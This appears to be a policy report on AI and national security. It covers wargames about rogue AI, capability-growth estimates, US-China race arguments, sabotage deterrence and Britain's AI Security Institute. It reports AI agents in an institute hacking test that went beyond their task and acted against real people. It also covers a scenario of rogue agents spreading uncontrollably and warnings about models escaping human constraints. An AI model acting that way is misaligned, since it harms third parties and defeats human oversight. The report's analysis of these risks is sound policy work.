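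Neither event was much like the second round of Robot Insurgency. Anthropic could obey because its models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. No company could carry out such an order for agents already running on thousands of other people's machines, whatever emergency powers the President used.

### A workshop in Ottawa and other games

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. This is a rare public example of a government office co-hosting such an event. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

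The participants considered five possible versions of the year 2030:

- AI stops improving and becomes easier to control.
- AI is very capable but short of AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways.
- Two or more parties each control a superintelligence.
- A single party controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control a superintelligence that already exists.

This method is better suited to questions about long-term policy than about the first few hours of a crisis. Participants in Ottawa could ask who should have been allowed to build an AI system, whereas a player in a RAND exercise has to decide whether to unplug the data centre running it. The recommendations included checks within companies to stop a chief executive and a few allies from taking sole control of a very powerful AI. Participants also suggested that nobody should develop AGI until a legitimate process had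 found the risk tolerable.

Canada could not carry out most of this alone. Its ministers could not give orders to OpenAI, whereas players in a simulated American cabinet can at least imagine doing so. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that avoiding the worst outcomes will probably take cooperation between the governments with authority over the most advanced companies. They suggest that other countries prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later.

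In other games, players represent rivals. Those in Intelligence Rising play competing governments and technology companies as AI advances over several years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years, and noticed that races to build AI were destabilising and that company and national interests were hard to align. RAND's Principals Committee cannot produce such a race in the same way, because all its players are on one side and the script determines what China does.

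The AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes detailed forecasts, has used exercises to help its writers imagine how governments and companies might react. About 25 exercises informed its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also drew on tabletop exercises for a plan to delay superintelligence. The results of these exercises are hard to examine separately because they are incorporated into a forecast.

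### How far AI moves during a government review

Several of these exercises assume that AI will advance faster than governments can respond. Measurements of current models allow a rough comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on 20 November 2026. The paper measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. On METR's largely software tasks, the length at which models succeed half the time has been doubling about every 110 days.

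If the trend continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) in d days. The table applies this formula to deadlines the government set in 2026.

| Government task | Time allowed | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a newly released model into Pentagon use | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Develop the NSA's classified benchmark | 60 days | 1.5 times |
| Update the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | 90 days | 1.8 times |
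| Revise the rules for buying AI | 120 days | 2.1 times |
| Remove Claude from Pentagon systems | 180 days | 3.1 times |

Suppose a department begins a 120-day review of how its staff should supervise AI agents. On METR's newer tests, the best public models can complete tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, or between three and four working days. By the end of the review, the figure would be about 57 hours. If the department then spent the rest of the year approving contracts and training staff, the figure would reach about 270 hours. A rule requiring a person to check the agent's work after every task might have seemed strict at the start, but by then each check could cover nearly seven weeks' work.

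This is very fast, but it is not in itself a fast takeoff. METR's figure measures the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time. A model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent, since it may just lose track of its work less often. Progress on software tasks also may not carry over to running a factory or persuading a foreign government.

A fast takeoff also requires AI progress to speed up further progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call progress "fast" if it is rapid and leaves AI much more capable by 2030. They call it "accelerating" if it speeds up, perhaps because AI automates AI research, and AI reaches human level by 2030. It becomes "exponential" at a further stage, when many AGI systems work in parallel and quickly produce something far beyond human ability. METR's trend of steady doubling is exponential in the mathematical sense, but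 by itself it fits the path they call "fast".

Suppose the first doubling of task length takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before because AI is helping with the research. After 120 days, task length would be a little more than twice its starting level, almost the same as with steady doubling. After a year it would be about 30 times its starting level, compared with ten times under steady doubling. After 17 months it would be nearly 8,000 times, compared with 26. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would probably slow growth well before then.

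The two paths look the same at the end of the first review, which is a problem for governments. METR's own estimates give some reason for concern. In March 2025 it put the doubling time at about seven months over the previous six years, so the pace has since roughly doubled. The faster pace could be the start of the feedback that a takeoff requires, or it could be a one-time improvement from new training methods, followed by steady growth at the higher rate. To tell these apart, officials would need to know how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies, and most of that information belongs to the companies.

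### What a game can show

Girven says RAND's exercises are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events, and they seem well suited to that. If experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable machines and nobody knows where to find one, that is useful to know even if no AI ever takes over a factory. The case for providing something is stronger when several groups ask for it.

The games are much weaker evidence of what a real president would do. The players had only two hours, faced no company lobbyists and had no careers at stake. They also chose to take part, and RAND recruited partly among officials who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it. A real committee would include people who had never thought about rogue agents. There were also few runs. If only half of all possible groups would ask for some capability, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four groups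 in a set of runs asked for it.

The design of a scenario also strongly influences its result. By the time players in Robot Insurgency learned what they were facing, the agents had already spread across the world. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but this was close to being a premise of the scenario. If the designers had confined the rogue model to one company's data centre, players might have focused mainly on contacting the company and cutting the power.

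Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise loss of control. They thought the possible harm justified this, although it was unclear how loss of control might happen. The work's donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of research on the dangers of AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they did. But an institute with different interests might have tested other crises, such as a false alarm that led the government to shut down harmless systems.

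RAND has proposed rerunning the scenario with some groups able to identify the attacker quickly, or starting with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing their choices with those of other groups would be more informative than asking players what they wish they had. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly still made the same choices as the others, faster attribution would be less valuable than the first players believed.

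Even a good exercise helps only if someone acts on its findings. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials found that it was unclear which agency was in charge and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. The draft report was ready in October, but both problems remained when Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later.

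## The fear that another state reaches superintelligence first

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise could not agree on how much China would gain by building AGI before the United States did. Trump has taken a side on that question. In the first section of NSPM-11 he promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", as the White House text puts it. The case for racing to get such an advantage has five premises:

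1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. A rival could get it first.
3. The first state to have it could keep the lead.
4. Government backing makes a state more likely to be first.
5. Racing does not create dangers greater than those of losing.

Someone who thinks each of the five premises is independent and 80 percent likely should give the whole argument only about a 33 percent chance of being right. The argument still matters at those odds, because few governments would ignore a one in three chance of permanent military inferiority.

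### Would superintelligence win a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons a few decades newer than Iraq's defeated its huge army in a 100-hour ground campaign. If superintelligent researchers could fit decades of weapons development into a few years, a country slightly behind in AI might soon be as badly outmatched as Iraq was. Mythos's hacking ability and the encryption findings make this easier to believe than it was in 2024.

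But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely attack another. The attacker would have to destroy all of the defender's weapons before any could be launched. If the defender has 300 missiles and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per missile, there is roughly one chance in four that at least one survives.

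This calculation assumes that the attacker succeeds or fails against each missile separately. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable them all at once. But the attacker could not rehearse it on the real system, and Fearon notes that the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical computers off any network. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a threat that reaching AGI first would not protect a country from.

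His argument is strong when applied to invasion and nuclear attack, but weaker for other uses of power. A state with superintelligence might dominate trade, espionage and wars between smaller countries without ever threatening its rival's survival. Leaders might also believe a decisive advantage exists when it does not. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

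### How far behind is China?

In April 2026 CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

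A week later, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a joint test of K3's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), so K3 was evidently weaker at hacking than people's liking for its answers would suggest.

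Even so, a large gap in scores can amount to a lag of only a few months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, released in October, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's, released in June. It also cites the institute's July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

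Other measures of the gap give different results. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model but is 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, which is hard to convert into months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

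Chinese models already in use seem to be three to nine months behind American ones. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 110 days. At that rate, a country four months behind would have models that handle tasks about half as long as the leader's, and a country eight months behind would have models that handle tasks less than a quarter as long. The true gap may be wider, because American developers have stronger models that they have not released, including those that found weaknesses in encryption, though Chinese companies might be holding models back too.

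Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety.

Suppose China is six months behind and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China makes a full year's progress in that time, it catches up. But if a third of China's progress comes from American models and chips, and the United States cuts that off, China makes only eight months' progress and is still four months behind. The United States could therefore slow down for longer and keep its lead if its developers were better at stopping distillation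 and theft.

Distillation is also a poor way to reach superintelligence first, because it requires a better model to copy, and a developer that has caught up no longer has one. Stolen weights are more dangerous because they can close the gap at once, and the thief can then do its own research from the same starting point. This is the best reason for the government to help protect weights.

The thief would still need chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few because it wanted to make its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies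 rent in data centres abroad. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but a chip shortage would probably hurt a country more if it had to make discoveries through its own experiments than if it were following another country.

### Could the first state stay ahead?

A short lead becomes permanent only if progress speeds up. In the invented case described earlier, AI helps with AI research, and each doubling of task length takes 20 percent less time than the one before. A leader four months ahead starts with models that handle tasks about twice as long as its rival's models can. They handle tasks about five times as long a year into the takeoff, and nearly 150 times as long after 17 months. If the doubling time stayed constant, the ratio would remain about two.

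*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research. A few months' lead would matter a great deal if they are right about the date and the speedup.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a lead is hard to keep. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. A state with superintelligence could try to stop its rivals by hacking their data centres instead of bombing them, but it would still be attacking a nuclear power. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

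### A government-led project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought a start-up could not be trusted with superintelligence and could not protect it from China. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily and their best researchers to move to a secure site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with multiyear contracts and the highest priority for supplies.

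There is a reasonable practical case for a single government project. It could combine the country's best chips and researchers, which are now split among companies. The government can also approve power stations, check job applicants against intelligence files and guard buildings with soldiers. The original Manhattan Project produced a bomb within three years of the army taking charge.

But the atomic bomb had no commercial market, so the government had to pay for it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion (somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money), whereas American AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions, as DW notes, so government money would add proportionately much less. Governments also sometimes pick the wrong technology. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to lead the world in AI, and spent ten years on specialised computers for logical reasoning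 while the industry moved towards cheaper general-purpose machines.

A single project would also leave fewer independent people to notice its mistakes, and would give a president control over the only superintelligence. Critics of the commission added that it had offered little evidence of a similar Chinese programme. If China had no such programme, an American one might lead Beijing to start its own.

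Trump has not followed the recommendation. NSPM-11 relies on partnerships with several companies. The Genesis Mission, which the White House has compared to the Manhattan Project, does not put the developers under government command.

### What racing adds to the danger

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection as Fearon that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. The consequences get worse as models become more capable, and a rushed model that is good at hacking or biology could contribute to a catastrophe. He also fears that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first.

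Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks speed could make the race to AGI safer. In her view, the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Her argument supports speed only when it comes with openness, but competition is more likely to produce speed in secret, because racing states tend to hide their work. The NSA's benchmark and the encryption findings are secret, and much of the advice to developers is to reveal less.

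In a simple game, two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or race, and their incentives depend heavily on the danger. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

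Now suppose that a state racing alone could lose control of its AI, and that this danger cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A now does better to hold back if B does, because 3 is more than 2.5, but it still does better to race if B races, so it has to guess what B will do. If B holds back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from holding back and 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, from racing. A should hold back only if p is more than two-thirds.

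The worse the disaster would be, the smaller the chance of it needed to change the game. If losing control counts as 0, a 37.5 percent chance of disaster reduces the expected payoff from 4 to 2.5. If it counts as −20, because it might kill everyone, about 6 percent is enough. A government can therefore reject the case for racing even if it thinks it would probably keep control.

The game leaves out the harm that a runaway AI would do to other states. A could suffer from B's disaster even if A had held back. This gives A a reason to want an agreement, but A has a reason to hold back alone only if doing so makes B slow down or reduces the pressure on B to cut corners on safety.

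### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence as another response to this fear. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper argues that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They could spy on the project, corrupt a training run, hack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every major power knew this, none would try to get far ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. It opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI partly because such a project would invite sabotage.

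Unlike many arguments for racing, the proposal gives serious weight to the rival's point of view. If Washington would consider sabotaging a Chinese superintelligence, it should expect Beijing to consider sabotaging an American one. The proposal also includes practical steps, such as putting large data centres far from cities and letting rivals verify some of what happens there.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubts that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. A missile launch is visible, but nobody knows exactly which model or training run would count as a bid for dominance. A company can also spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its weights, so bombing one building might start a war and do little to stop the work.

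Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent, because it works best if the victim thinks it was an accident, while a threat deters only if the victim knows who is making it and why. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI company whose training run failed might likewise fix the fault and start again.

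Sabotage could still delay a project, and a three-month delay would be valuable near a takeoff. But leaders would also be most frightened then, and would have the least time to find out whether a failed training run was an attack.

### Gradual competition

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that governments should prepare for AGI without staking everything on a single race. They took the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" seriously, but noted that new technology rarely changes the balance of power by itself. How effectively militaries and businesses adopt it usually matters more.

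A country with slightly weaker models but better access to them might get more done than its rival. When Germany invaded France in 1940, the two sides had similar numbers of tanks, and many of the French ones had thicker armour. The Germans won largely because they concentrated their tanks, gave them radios and coordinated them with aircraft. The official who got far more done with Claude at home than on government systems had a similar problem with how the technology was deployed.

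If this is how competition works, a six-month gap is worth worrying about but does not justify an emergency programme. Governments would do better to train staff, protect infrastructure and buy good models quickly. According to Kreps and Brundage's collection, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, later identified five separate AI races between the two countries.

Gradual competition fits the history of technology better than the other strategies, but it is vulnerable to a fast takeoff. A government that waited for a new model to spread through the economy would have little time to respond if the next one arrived weeks later. The strategy therefore needs a warning system, especially information on how much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies.

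### Negotiated restraint

In the second version of the game, both states do best if each has good reason to expect the other to hold back. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, made the same point in an interview in Zhang (2026), *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*. He said that if one side refuses limits, others have little reason to slow down alone. He suggested starting with shared ways of detecting and responding to AI incidents.

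The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This meets one of the main requests from players in the Robot Insurgency exercise, although a channel is useful only if each side reports its own accidents.

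After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's own account of the meeting is short and adds little (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced limits the training of more capable models. Even the agreement on military decisions would be hard to verify, because a software change could let the same drone fire without a person's approval.

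Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and Brundage's collection, explain that verification is so difficult because military and civilian AI often use the same chips and models. Inspectors can recognise a missile factory, but checking a promise about AI would mean examining a rival's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The cartel could make promises about weapons easier to check, but it would help less with a civilian laboratory training a superintelligence.

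Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Such pressure makes racing less rewarding for China, but it may also make Chinese officials less willing to believe that the United States would ever hold back. McGuire may still be right that China would negotiate more seriously if it were further behind. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) describes the two sides' shared interest in keeping rogue systems from escaping and avoiding AI attacks on each other.

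### China's own warnings

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning. In *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warns that military AI shortens the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

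Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Some readers may see it as the journal's view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely. But China's national AI safety framework, updated in September, also covers loss of control, as Miailhe noted.

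Qing Yuan's essay calls for firm safety limits and permanent human control, but it also calls for faster economic use of AI and does not propose slowing down. It blames "individual countries" for export controls that damage trust, and recommends starting cooperation in less sensitive fields, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. An American official could reasonably read the essay as a sincere warning, an argument for lifting chip controls, or both.

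Chinese companies are interested in AI self-improvement, the process feared in the essay. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may be racing to build better products rather than to gain the decisive advantage that Americans fear.

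### The duty to collect intelligence on foreign AI

In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump directed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". This covers chips, data centres, training data, models and their uses, and foreign AI policies. The Secretary of State must plan how to share the findings with allies. Neither task has a deadline, unlike many others in the memorandum.

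A mistaken estimate of a rival's progress can drive a whole programme. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. This evidence came too late to change the decision to race, and the project, which by then had other purposes, continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

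The phrase "strategic competitiveness" also raises the question of whether the NSA could give OpenAI a better training method that it found in a Chinese laboratory. An order President Biden signed in 2022 ruled out collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. An official could argue that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but China could use the same argument to justify stealing from Google.

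Public assessments give only part of the answer. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Influence can come from selling cheap, useful models, so this judgment does not show that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. The official assessments of 2026 described above are narrower. CAISI measured the ability of particular Chinese models, while the NSA, the FBI and CISA described how Chinese companies copied American ones. These assessments help in judging the second premise, but they reveal little about what Chinese leaders intend.

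### Faster and more restricted

Fear of China leads officials both to hurry American companies and to restrict them. In section 2(a) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". He had also rejected the longer testing period proposed in May out of concern for the American lead. Bessent called the companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

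The same fear supports limits on what the companies may do. A model that gives the United States an advantage is also worth stealing, so officials want fewer people to have access to it. If the armed forces depend on the model, officials also want protection from its maker, which is the reason for the no-disable rule. The request for a pause reportedly arose in part because intelligence officials worried that China might take the companies' work on encryption.

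These aims can conflict. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, trains a model that designs much better chips. Both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department want to stay ahead of China, but the Pentagon wants the model within 30 days, while Commerce wants to keep it from all foreign nationals. A third of Larkfield's engineers are foreign, and if Commerce bans them from using the model, Larkfield cannot easily deliver the version the Pentagon wants.

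Estimating how far behind China is does not settle such a dispute. If China is nine months behind, Larkfield can probably take a month for extra security work. If China is three months behind, the same month would use up a third of the lead, but China could also exploit a theft more easily. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for the secret estimates and also leads the task force on how AI companies behave. Congress could better judge his advice on restrictions if someone outside the task force also reviewed his estimates of the Chinese threat.

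## How Britain and China divide control

Britain has strong intelligence agencies but few frontier developers of its own, so it depends on models that American companies own. China has several developers close to the frontier and laws that let the state demand their help. Comparing them helps distinguish a government's legal power over a company from its actual influence on what the company's models do.

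### A civilian institute with help from the spies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It opened that November as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom previously held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry.

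GCHQ is the British counterpart of the NSA. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and public bodies on defending their networks. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the NCSC now helps AISI design its hacking tests. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces guidance on using AI for defence that AISI and the NCSC wrote together.

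In the United States, CAISI runs the open tests and the NSA runs the secret ones, while Britain gives a civilian body the lead and lets it draw on expertise from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Like the NSA, GCHQ has a conflict of interest because it can either report a software flaw or keep it for spying, so a company might wonder what will happen to the flaws its model finds. GCHQ has published its procedure for making that choice, but not the individual decisions.

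A company might also worry about AISI's own security. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work about a month and a half later, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the NCSC helped make these changes.

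### Three agreements without legal force

DSIT signed a memorandum with each of the three companies in 2025. In DSIT's February *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue research with AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's July *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer about AISI, with a partnership that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. It also mentions defence and security among the areas where the UK and OpenAI might develop "sovereign solutions".

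The third, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (2025), dates from December. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and work with it on ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. DSIT (2025) added that the Google DeepMind memorandum contains no financial commitments. Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI memorandum commits the company to giving AISI access to models before release, although both companies had already been doing so. If either stopped, Britain could not sue for breach of the memorandum.

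### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest hacking test so far shows what it gains from a company's cooperation. The test uses a cyber range, a practice network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

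The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak point planted for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
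|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs give about 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this range at least 78 percent of the time. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks, especially ones with staff watching for intruders. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, so the exact figures are a little uncertain.

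AISI ran the test on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, within about a week of its launch. It used a version with the cyber safeguards switched off, which only OpenAI could supply. An outsider with an ordinary account would mostly have measured how often the model refused.

The result supported OpenAI's judgment that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI released it anyway, with safeguards, and AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC responded by telling British organisations to reassess their defences. Such advice was much of what Britain could do about a model that an American company had decided to sell.

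### Washington asks the companies to wait

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

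The pressure came at least partly from the American government. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, with the aim of securing American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". A year earlier, the American and British governments had promised in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI.

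The administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that at least OpenAI's cooperation resumed. The interruption had lasted 17 days, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

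They also point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it one. If Larkfield, the invented American developer from earlier sections, refuses to share a model, AISI can tell ministers, say so publicly, ask CAISI what it found, or advise British departments not to buy the model. It can also open an account after the launch and test what any customer gets, unless Larkfield sells only to approved American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

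The British government has so far chosen not to try to compel AI developers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on them. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Budget had put another £500 million into a package that includes testing, AI-powered cyber defence and protection for schools and hospitals, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

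Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Inspectors inside a company would learn far more than testers who receive a finished model a week before launch. They would need the company's invitation or a law giving them access, and it would have to be an American law for work done in San Francisco.

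### Influence over weights held abroad

Britain does have some leverage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that companies value AISI's work, which has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release. Other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Companies also have their own reasons to fix serious flaws that AISI reports to them.

Britain has more control over Google DeepMind because the company's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, where British law applies to them. But Google has owned the company since 2014 and could store the model weights in any of its data centres. Ministers gained wide powers to block foreign takeovers of British AI companies on security grounds only in 2022, eight years after the acquisition.

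Parliament could also make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer might comply, or it might withhold the model from British customers while foreign hackers could still use it. Apple's experience suggests that even a binding order has limits. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. That August, after American objections, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Press reports in October described a new order limited to British users.

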